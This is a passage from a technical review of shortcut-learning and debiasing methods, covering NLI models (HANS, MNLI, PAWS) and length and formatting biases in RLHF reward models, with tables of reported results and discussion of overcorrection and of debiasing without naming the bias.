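On MNLI-hard, confidence regularization gained 1.5 points, half as much as product of experts. The difference was larger on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Models trained on QQP learn to answer "duplicate" when the questions share most of their words. PAWS is a challenge set of question pairs that use nearly the same words but mostly aren't duplicates.

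| Training method | QQP duplicates (%) | QQP non-duplicates (%) | PAWS duplicates (%) | PAWS non-duplicates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularization preserved accuracy on duplicates better than product of experts did, but it corrected far fewer of the errors on non-duplicates. Both methods lowered accuracy on QQP itself. Part of the gain from product of experts may come from a general shift towards answering "not a duplicate," which raises accuracy on the non-duplicates in PAWS but lowers it on the duplicates.

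Utama and colleagues trace the weak result to the training data. Overlap features alone solve almost 80% of QQP's training examples. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP's training examples, compared with 12% of MNLI's. The flattened targets are therefore close to uniform for much of QQP and contain little information. The method needs enough training examples that the shortcut doesn't solve. With 2,500 PAWS examples added to the training data, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on the rest of PAWS, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training.

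### What confidence regularization would do to a reward model

For a preference pair, the scaling formula multiplies the teacher's reward margin $m_t$ by $1-b_y$, so the flattened probability of the chosen response is $\sigma\big((1-b_y)\,m_t\big)$. A teacher margin of 2 becomes 0.8 if a length-only model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.6. The new reward model would rank the two responses in the same order but with less confidence.

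The weakness of this approach is that the new model learns from the teacher rather than directly from the true label. Suppose the shorter response was chosen, the teacher wrongly gives it a margin of −1, and $b_y$ is 0.4. The target margin is then −0.6, so the new model learns to prefer the rejected response with 65% probability.

Such errors are common in reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, tracked the margins of reward models on their own training pairs. Most margins stayed near zero, and when a model confidently preferred the wrong response, that response was nearly always the longer one. Debiasing is meant to correct these errors, but a teacher model would pass most of them on to its student.

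### The cost in reward models

Several groups have measured accuracy on held-out preference pairs before and after debiasing. *ODIN* (2024) tested its two-headed reward model, which scores quality and length separately, on the OpenAssistant dataset. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested the same design on WebGPT, a dataset of human judgments about answers to open-ended questions. It also tested length balancing, which discards training pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often at each difference in length.

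The last column of the table averages the two columns before it, which gives roughly the accuracy on a test set where longer and shorter responses win equally often.

| Dataset and training method | All pairs (%) | Longer response chosen (%) | Shorter response chosen (%) | Equal weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, ordinary | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 | 63.1 |
| OpenAssistant, two heads | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 | 63.9 |
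| WebGPT, ordinary | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 58.2 |
| WebGPT, length balancing | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| WebGPT, two heads | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 57.9 |
| WebGPT, adaptive method | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 |

On OpenAssistant, the chosen response was the longer one in 66% of test pairs. The two-headed model lost 4.4 points of accuracy on those pairs and gained 6.1 on the others, for a small overall loss. If the two groups were weighted equally, the same changes would produce a small gain. Most of the loss therefore comes from the mix of pairs in the test set, as in the worked example.

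Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument about their own method, which slightly lowered overall accuracy. They point out that a model that ranked responses by length alone would score 100% on pairs where the longer response was preferred, so lower accuracy on those pairs can mean that the model no longer uses the shortcut. It can also mean that the model now undervalues useful detail, and splitting the results by length doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

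The results on WebGPT look more like overcorrection. Both standard methods left the reward model less accurate on pairs where the longer response had won than on pairs where the shorter one had, and rewards became slightly negatively correlated with length. The failure rate on pairs where the longer response had won rose from 19.5% to 44.3% with length balancing and to 45.1% with two heads.

Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and attribute the failures to treating length the same way for every prompt. But they classified the pairs only by which response had won, without examining the prompts. In some of these pairs, the judge may have rewarded padding, and a debiased model should disagree with the judge about those.

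Their adaptive method adds a third component, which sets the weight of the length score based on the prompt. This raised accuracy on WebGPT to 63.2%, one point above ordinary training. With two other base models, it scored 0.3 and 1.2 points below ordinary training, while the standard methods lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points. Adjusting the weight for each prompt therefore seems to prevent most of the loss of accuracy. But the component learns from the judges' choices, so if judges favor padding on certain kinds of prompt, it will learn to reward padding there too.

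### How much of the loss comes from having less data?

*A Long Way to Go* found larger losses in accuracy from length balancing on three datasets. The table also gives the accuracy of always choosing the longer response, and the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Always choosing the longer (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Correlation before and after |
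|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 80.0 | 73.1 | 0.67, 0.62 |

Losing the shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 6.9 points although the rewards remained almost as strongly correlated with length as before. On WebGPT, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, but always choosing the longer response beats guessing by only 5.7 points. Balancing also discards training pairs, and a model trained on fewer pairs does worse regardless of shortcuts. A fair test would compare the model trained on balanced data with one trained on a random sample of the same size.

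Another intervention in the same study reduced the correlation with length without lowering accuracy. It added training pairs in which the preferred response answers the prompt and the rejected response answers a different prompt. Accuracy rose to 62.5% on WebGPT and 72.6% on Stack, and stayed at 80% on RLCD. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, so the models still used length. A reward model can evidently rely less on length and keep its in-distribution accuracy if it learns something useful instead.

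### How strong should the debiasing be?

In an ablation published in December 2025, Li and colleagues tried seven values, from 0.1 to 10, of the coefficient $\lambda$ that sets the strength of their penalty on information about length. At 0.1, the model behaved much like an ordinary one. RewardBench accuracy was highest at 1, where the length bias had already fallen substantially, and dropped sharply at 10.

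Results on RM-Bench, another set of test pairs, help explain the drop. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect response. The incorrect response has the longer or more elaborate style in hard pairs, the correct one does in easy pairs, and the styles match in the rest. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9% and on matching pairs from 73.6% to 71.3%. The average of the three stayed at about 70%.

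Most of this is the trade-off from the worked example, where accuracy rises on pairs where the shortcut fails and falls on pairs where it works. That trade-off doesn't explain the 2.3-point drop on pairs with matching styles, because style can't help a model there. The stronger penalty seems to have removed some information about quality as well.

### Do gains on RewardBench contradict the NLI finding?

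With moderate-strength debiasing, Li and colleagues report better RewardBench results and less bias. Liu and colleagues also report a RewardBench gain from training on pairs with swapped prompts. In NLI, debiasing usually lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, but those figures come from held-out MNLI data, whereas RewardBench is a separate collection of pairs. If longer responses win less often in RewardBench than in the training data, a debiased model can do better on RewardBench and worse on pairs held out from the training data, and its RewardBench gain would resemble a gain on HANS.

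However, debiasing can lower accuracy on test data from another source if the shortcut also works there. When Bu and colleagues tested their WebGPT models on Stack, where longer responses also tend to be preferred, length balancing lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 54.2% and using two heads lowered it to 54.4%.

The shortcut may also not have helped predict the training labels. Li and colleagues trained their length-debiased models on a dataset in which the chosen responses were shorter on average, yet an ordinary reward model still gave longer responses higher scores on RM-Bench. Removing a preference that the training labels don't support needn't lower accuracy, even on held-out pairs. Similarly, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which corrects rewards for length after training, improved strongly biased reward models most and barely changed weakly biased ones.

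Some of the gains may not come from debiasing. In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right" at the start of some training responses. In one version, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses, so it didn't help predict the label. Penalizing information about the phrase still raised accuracy on unaltered test pairs from 85.7% to 88.2% when 20% of the data contained it, and from 87.0% to 89.8% at 40%, but not at 80%. InfoRM, a method that compresses a reward model's representations without targeting any particular bias, reached 90.3% in the 20% setting. Both methods probably reduce overfitting in general, as training BERT to copy a teacher model did.

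The RewardBench results are therefore compatible with the NLI finding, but they don't test it.

### The comparison that would settle it

A direct test would be to train an ordinary and a debiased reward model on the same pairs, several times each, and measure both on held-out pairs from the same dataset in their natural proportions. If the NLI finding carries over, the debiased model should be less accurate overall, with the loss mainly on pairs where the longer response won. It should do at least as well as the ordinary model when those pairs and the pairs where the shorter response won are weighted equally. *ODIN* reports these figures for one dataset, and they fit the prediction, but the overall difference is only 0.9 points. At 70% accuracy on 5,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.65 points, so confirming a difference that small requires repeated training runs and a large test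 set.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to train a model with the same penalty on a random attribute, such as a coin flip for each pair, to measure any benefit from reduced overfitting. The second is to have people who check the responses carefully judge the pairs where the debiased and ordinary models disagree. If they side with the debiased model, the lost accuracy was agreement with biased labels, but if they side with the ordinary model, debiasing removed something that mattered.

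Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the debiased reward model is better for training a policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that successful debiasing, a shift to another bias, and overcorrection can produce identical scores on a fixed set of test responses, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each one. The outcomes differ in which new responses the policy learns to produce, and the fixed test set doesn't contain those responses.

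## Do the gains reach beyond the bias that was targeted?

Training against word overlap raises accuracy on HANS, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at inference in general. MNLI contains other shortcuts, probably including some that nobody has named. Likewise, a reward model that no longer favors long responses may still favor lists or flattery.

### Three corrections, many test sets

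In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base on MNLI with corrections for three biases, one at a time. For word overlap, they reused the bias-only model of Clark and colleagues. For partial input, they trained a RoBERTa model on hypotheses alone, and it scored 60.4% on MNLI's mismatched development set. For length, they trained a classifier on the lengths of the two sentences, and it scored 41.3%, only 6.1 points above the majority baseline.

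They used each bias-only model for both reweighting (RW) and product of experts (PoE). The scores below are percentages, each the median of three runs.

| Test set | Ordinary | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Partial input, RW | Partial input, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Misleading hypotheses, MNLI | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
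| Misleading hypotheses, SNLI | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Misleading single words | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Average transfer | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

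Using product of experts to reduce reliance on word overlap raised HANS accuracy by 7.2 points, but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain misleading clues. It also lowered the average transfer score across four NLI test sets from other sources by 1.4 points. One of those four sets is scored by a correlation instead of accuracy.

All six corrections lowered the transfer average, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The six comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear because they all use the same ordinary model, and a lucky score for that model would make every correction look harmful. Belinkov and colleagues had found small gains on 9 of 12 other test sets with a different method. Neither result suggests that removing one shortcut makes a model much better at NLI in general.

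The corrections for length barely changed accuracy on the length test but lowered HANS accuracy to 56.9% and 59.5%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop. HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, so some of it may be due to chance, though accuracy fell with both methods.

Some gains extended beyond the targeted bias. Correcting for word overlap improved accuracy on the synonym and antonym test by up to 2.2 points. The hypotheses in that test differ from their premises by only a few words, so word overlap is high there too. Correcting for partial input improved accuracy by up to 3.5 points on pairs where single words point to the wrong label, and many of those words are in the hypothesis. Both test sets probably contain the targeted shortcut in another form.

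Debiasing also affects a model differently than general improvement does. Across the ten models that Liu and colleagues compared, from older networks to large pretrained ones, accuracy on HANS correlated relatively strongly with accuracy on both the set with misleading single words and a set of MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped. But correcting BERT for word overlap raised its HANS accuracy and slightly lowered its accuracy on the other two sets.

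### Combining the corrections

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct for all three biases at once. The first multiplies the weights from reweighting, so an example's weight is $\prod_j (1-b_y^{\,j})$, where $b_y^{\,j}$ is the probability that bias-only model $j$ gives to the correct label. The second includes all the bias-only models in the product of experts, so that $\hat p_k \propto p_k \prod_j b_k^{\,j}$. The third trains three models by reweighting, one for each bias, and ensembles them.

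| Method | HANS | Misleading hypotheses, MNLI | Length mismatch | Average transfer | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Multiplied weights | 54.6 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| Joint product of experts | 61.5 | 70.4 | 79.9 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| Ensemble | 72.5 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 58.1 | 84.5 |

Only the ensemble worked. It scored higher on HANS than any of its three members, and its scores on the other sets in this table did not drop.

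The other two methods may have failed because they count shared evidence more than once. If three bias-only models agree on an example, multiplying their weights gives $(1-b_y)^3$, which is debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 3$. A product of experts has the same problem. Suppose the longer response in a preference dataset always has more paragraphs and wins 80% of the time. A length-only model and a paragraph-only model each learn a margin of ln 4, or 1.39, in favor of the longer response. The margins add to 2.77, but the data support only 1.39, so the main model learns a margin of −1.39. It therefore favors the shorter of two otherwise equal responses with 80% probability. A single bias-only model with both features as input would avoid this error.

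Combining corrections can work. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used bias-only models for overlap and hypothesis artifacts, and improved accuracy on the test set for each bias. Liu and colleagues added a length model, which had lowered HANS accuracy when used alone.

The ensemble uses three models at test time, and ensembles often do better than single models anyway. The experiment has no comparison with an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models. Averaging alone may not explain the gain, because in a separate test with larger models and more data, an ensemble of three ordinary RoBERTa models scored 77.5% on HANS, while a single one scored 79.6%.

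More varied training data produced broader gains than any correction for a single bias. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on four NLI datasets instead of MNLI alone, HANS accuracy rose from 72.0% to 77.0% and the transfer average from 62.0% to 63.4%. Accuracy didn't fall on any of the challenge sets. Much of the benefit came from ANLI's deliberately difficult examples. But the added data included SNLI, so the SNLI test of misleading hypotheses is a weaker test of transfer.

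### Debiased models still encode the bias

One possible reason for narrow gains is that the model learns a specific adjustment for the targeted feature and little else. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined what debiased BERT models still represent. They used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property from a model's internal representation of an input. Their probes were linear and predicted one of three properties:

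- whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise
- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words, such as "nobody"

They balanced the probing data so that half of the examples had the property.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily a probe finds the information, so they also measured compression. The probe receives labeled examples in successive blocks, and a probe trained on the earlier blocks predicts the labels of the next one. Each label costs the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave it. Compression is the cost of guessing divided by the total cost:

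$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ the number of labels and $L_{\text{online}}$ the total cost in bits. With 10,000 examples and two labels, guessing costs 10,000 bits. A compression of 4 means that the probe needed only 2,500.

Debiasing made full word overlap on MNLI easier to read from BERT's representation. Compression, which is higher when the bias is easier to read, was 1.9 before BERT learned the task, 3.2 after ordinary training and 3.6 to 4.9 after debiasing. Within debiased focal loss, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 increased compression further. Across methods, the models that improved most on challenge sets also tended to have the highest compression. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.76 in six of the seven combinations of bias and dataset, and −0.26 for negative words on MNLI. Each correlation covers only six to eight models.

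On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of debiased focal loss were exceptions, improving HANS accuracy while lowering compression for overlap. Compression rose only slightly after debiasing on nine probes for general linguistic properties, such as tense, so the larger change was specific to the bias.

These results show that debiasing can succeed without removing the feature from the representation, but they don't show that the model still relies on the feature in the original way. A model that has learned to discount high overlap must still detect it, and a reward model that has learned to subtract points for length must still measure it. Mendelson and Belinkov note that easier extraction isn't necessarily bad. Their result fits the idea that debiasing teaches a narrow adjustment, but they didn't test whether the models with the highest compression generalized worst to other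 biases.

Their HANS measure also can't rule out overcorrection. They counted only the pairs whose correct label is non-entailment, and a model can improve on those by predicting non-entailment more often.

### Test sets that reward the opposite bias

A method can also do well because it fits the way its test set was made. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this with VQA-CP, a test set for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Clark and colleagues had reported large gains for learned-mixin on the same test set.

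VQA-CP divides the questions of an existing dataset, VQA v2, into new training and test sets. The questions are sorted into 65 types by their first few words, then grouped by type and answer, and each group is assigned at random to one of the two sets. As a result, answers that are common for a question type in the training set tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa.

Suppose questions starting with "Is there a" have the answer "yes" 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. A program that answers at random with the training frequencies is right 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If it inverts the frequencies, it is right 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time, without looking at the image. Teney and colleagues built a program that inverts the frequencies in this way, and on some question types it beat the best published methods.

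They identify three practices that let methods benefit from this. Most methods use the fact that answers depend on the first words of the question. Many researchers also chose settings by accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, because it has no separate validation set. They usually measured in-distribution accuracy after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced. A method that inverts the training frequencies has little to invert in VQA v2, so this check doesn't reveal the loss of in-distribution accuracy.

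This doesn't prove that each published method works by inversion, and the problem only partly applies to NLI. HANS has equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments, so a model that simply reversed the overlap rule would score 50% overall. However, reversing the rule would still inflate its score on the non-entailment half alone.

RM-Bench allows a similar check of reward models. The more elaborate response is the correct one in its easy pairs and the incorrect one in its hard pairs, while in its normal pairs neither response is more elaborate. If style had no influence, accuracy would be about equal on all three types. The table shows the results for two kinds of correction.

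| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| Tulu | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu | Markdown features found in Tulu | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tulu | Markdown features found in Skywork | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

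The figures for GRM and FsfairX come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Length regression, the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimates the reward that responses of a given length usually get and subtracts it. It made GRM nearly neutral towards style but reversed FsfairX's bias. Reporting only the hard pairs, on which FsfairX gained 30 points, would make the method look successful for that model.

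The Tulu figures come from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. They compared 500 responses in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text, with plain-text copies. They then set to zero the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard pairs but fell by 5.1 on easy pairs and 1.0 on normal pairs, so the correction removed part of the bias without reversing it. Using features from another reward model, Skywork, reversed Tulu's bias and lowered accuracy on normal pairs by 10 points.

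### A length correction on new data

A correction can also behave differently on data other than those used to fit it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, fitted a length correction on grade-school math problems and tested it on RewardBench 2, a broad set of prompts and responses. For each problem they had a concise and a verbose correct answer, averaging 171 and 477 words. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over each group and took the difference as the "length direction" $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. The correction removes that direction from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ before the model computes its reward:

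$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The table shows results before and after the correction. The middle columns show how often each reward model scored a correct math answer higher than an incorrect one, and the last column shows the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Verbose correct answer (%) | Correlation with length |
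|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.267 → 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 0.465 → 0.496 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favored long answers, and the correction nearly eliminated the correlation between its scores and length. The four newer models penalized verbose math answers, probably because their developers had tried to remove length bias. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction reduced this penalty but raised the correlation with length on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues found no significant change in this correlation for the three Skywork models.

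They interpret the increase for AllenAI-Llama-8B as undoing an overcorrection. That fits the math results, but on RewardBench 2 this model already gave higher rewards to longer responses. It may treat length differently in math than elsewhere, in which case removing one direction can't correct both. The correlation also doesn't control for quality, so the longer responses in RewardBench 2 may be better.

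The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, so it partly reflects which prompts get long answers. The results were better within prompts. With new length directions fitted on AlpacaEval prompts, which are general instructions, the average size of the within-prompt correlation over the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on other AlpacaEval prompts. The two measures can disagree. When Lamparth and colleagues tested length regression, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but within AlpacaEval prompts it left all four newer models favoring shorter responses.

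Removing a direction can also remove useful behavior. Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement with the user from Skywork-Qwen-8B. On BigBench questions the model otherwise judged correctly, it favored a user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before the removal and 16.0% after. On questions it otherwise got wrong, it favored a user's correct suggestion 57.0% of the time before and 16.8% after.

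### Do the reward-model studies measure untargeted biases?

The gains mostly don't reach beyond the targeted bias. Fein and colleagues fitted separate corrections for length, expressions of uncertainty, answer position and agreement. They tested each correction on its own bias, and most on overall accuracy too, but they didn't report, for example, how removing the length direction affected agreement. Sun and colleagues also tested politeness. Polite phrases in the worse responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their method raised it to 66.0%. This appears to test whether the same procedure works for another bias, not whether removing Markdown features changes the effect of politeness.

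*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, from April 2026, comes closest to the NLI experiment. Its method targets five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. It finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature and replaces those activations with their median values. The effects on RewardBench were small. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points for both GRM and FsfairX on pairs where the better response was shorter, but fell by 1.1 points for GRM and 0.7 points for FsfairX on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs.

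The study also tested two corrections that target only length and measured all five features, which provides a small test of untargeted biases. In the experiment below, GRM scored five responses to each prompt. The table shows how often the highest-reward response had more of a feature than the lowest-reward one.

| Correction to GRM | Length (%) | Paragraphs (%) | Overlap with prompt (%) | Exclamation marks (%) | Bold text (%) |
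|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 25.7 | 39.1 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| Length regression | 52.7 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Neurons for all five features | 51.7 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 61.9 | 65.0 |

The fixed penalty overcorrected for length and made GRM favor responses with fewer paragraphs. It also weakened the preferences for bold text and exclamation marks, which it didn't target. For FsfairX, the same penalty raised accuracy from 71.1% to 77.3% on pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks. As in NLI, the effects seem to spread to features that occur with the targeted one, since longer responses have more room for paragraphs and bold text.

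All five are surface features, so these results don't show what a length correction does to flattery, overconfidence or factual errors. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty, it became more overconfident. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None measured enough untargeted features in the trained policy's responses to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature.

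## Can a bias be removed without naming it first?

Correcting a named bias mostly leaves other biases in place, and nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a dataset. From about 2020, NLI researchers looked for ways to build the bias-only model without specifying the biases in advance. Their methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, so a model picks them up earlier in training, from fewer examples or with fewer parameters. If a deliberately limited model gets an example right, a shortcut can probably solve it.

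### Do models learn shortcuts first?

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the assumption with an artificial shortcut. They added a digit to 30% of MNLI's training hypotheses, and the digit stood for the correct label in 60–90% of these, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the digit was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

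Sanh and colleagues found the same tendency with natural shortcuts. Their limited model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT-base. It scored 67% on MNLI, 99.8% on the entailment half of HANS and 0.4% on the non-entailment half, so it almost always followed the overlap rule. They also sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. In 43%, it had answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words.

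Negation and word overlap are simple features, as are length and formatting in preference data. Flattery may be harder for a limited model to detect because it depends on the prompt as well as the response.

### Four recipes

Utama and colleagues use BERT itself as the bias model, but train it on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes. They repeat the examples to make the model overconfident, because a model trained for one pass on 5,000 examples gave most of its answers a probability of only about 0.4. They then use the bias model's predictions on the other training examples in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization.

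A bias model that detects several shortcuts flags more examples, which leaves the main model less to learn from. Utama and colleagues therefore use annealing, which makes the bias model's predictions less confident as training proceeds. They raise its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 and rescale them, so that probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08.

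Sanh and colleagues train TinyBERT on the full dataset, freeze it and use it in a product of experts.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train a small and a large model together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ensemble}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{small}}$$

The second term encourages the ensemble to capture simple patterns with the small model. The method combines the two models' predictions as if they were conditionally independent given the label, to stop the large model from learning those patterns too. If both models learn the same clue, the ensemble counts it twice and its loss rises. The method keeps only the large model after training.

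*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model, without a product of experts, on a dataset that contains each of those examples λ times and every other example once.

### Results on MNLI and HANS

The table compares methods that use BERT-base as the main model. The row for overlap features shows a method that names its bias.

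| Bias model | Training method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| Overlap features | Product of experts | 82.9 | 67.9 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | Reweighting with annealing | 82.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 |
| TinyBERT | Product of experts | 81.4 | 68.8 |
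| TinyBERT | Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| One bias expert per class | Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 82.7 | 72.6 |

On HANS, the methods that don't require naming a bias did about as well as the one that does, though product of experts reduced accuracy on MNLI more. The HANS averages don't show that the model also became more likely to answer "non-entailment". With TinyBERT and product of experts, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailment half but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailment half. Accuracy on MNLI-hard didn't improve (77.0% before, 76.5% after), although TinyBERT had clearly learned the negation shortcut.

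There is some evidence of broader gains. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularization on four other NLI datasets. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points with the briefly trained bias model and 0.4 points with a bias model for word overlap.

Joint training had smaller effects. It raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS and from 75.6% to 77.6% on a version of MNLI-hard, but lowered accuracy on MNLI's mismatched set by one point.

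The last row of the table comes from *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023). With three labels, lowering the probability of one label raises the probabilities of the others, which can make a bias model confident for the wrong reasons. Jeon and colleagues therefore train a separate yes/no classifier for each label, such as "contradiction or not," and give more weight to the easy examples of that label. Without the separate classifiers, HANS accuracy fell from 72.6% to 68.5%.

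Preference pairs have only two outcomes, so this refinement is of little use for reward models. On QQP, which also has two labels, only the extra weight on easy examples could help. Accuracy on PAWS was 58.1%, compared with 57.4% for the best earlier method.

### Easy examples also teach the task

A limited model can learn legitimate evidence as well as shortcuts. When Clark and colleagues trained their small model alone and froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes not much better than chance. They suspect that the small model had learned "far more than just the bias." Sanh and colleagues ran into the same problem with a model of 41 million parameters, but TinyBERT worked as a frozen bias model because it was weaker.

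Even the briefly trained BERT had learned more than one kind of clue. It scored 48–50% on MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing. The extra accuracy could come from word overlap or from real inference.

The errors of a first model are also a rough guide to where shortcuts fail. On MNLI, the ordinary model of Liu and colleagues did worst on neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. These pairs made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the examples that Just Train Twice repeated. Since the method repeated 67% of all such pairs, the repeated examples must have made up about 30% of the training data. Most of them were hard for some other reason. The method raised accuracy on the worst group from 67.9% to 72.6% but lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%.

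Making a model weak enough to learn only shortcuts is harder in preference data than in NLI data. TinyBERT scored 17 points below BERT-base on MNLI, but Shen and colleagues' bias-only reward models nearly matched their main ones. Utama and colleagues stop training their bias model when it reaches 60–70% accuracy on unseen examples, but many fully trained reward models score no higher than that on held-out pairs.

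A weak reward model may also learn that incoherent answers are bad, which the main model should learn too. For tasks with many possible answers, Clark and colleagues partly address this problem by keeping the small model after training and using it only to rule out answers to which it assigns very low probability. On VQA-CP, this raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%. Similarly, a developer could use a weak reward model to reject the worst responses and the debiased model to rank the rest.

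### Label noise

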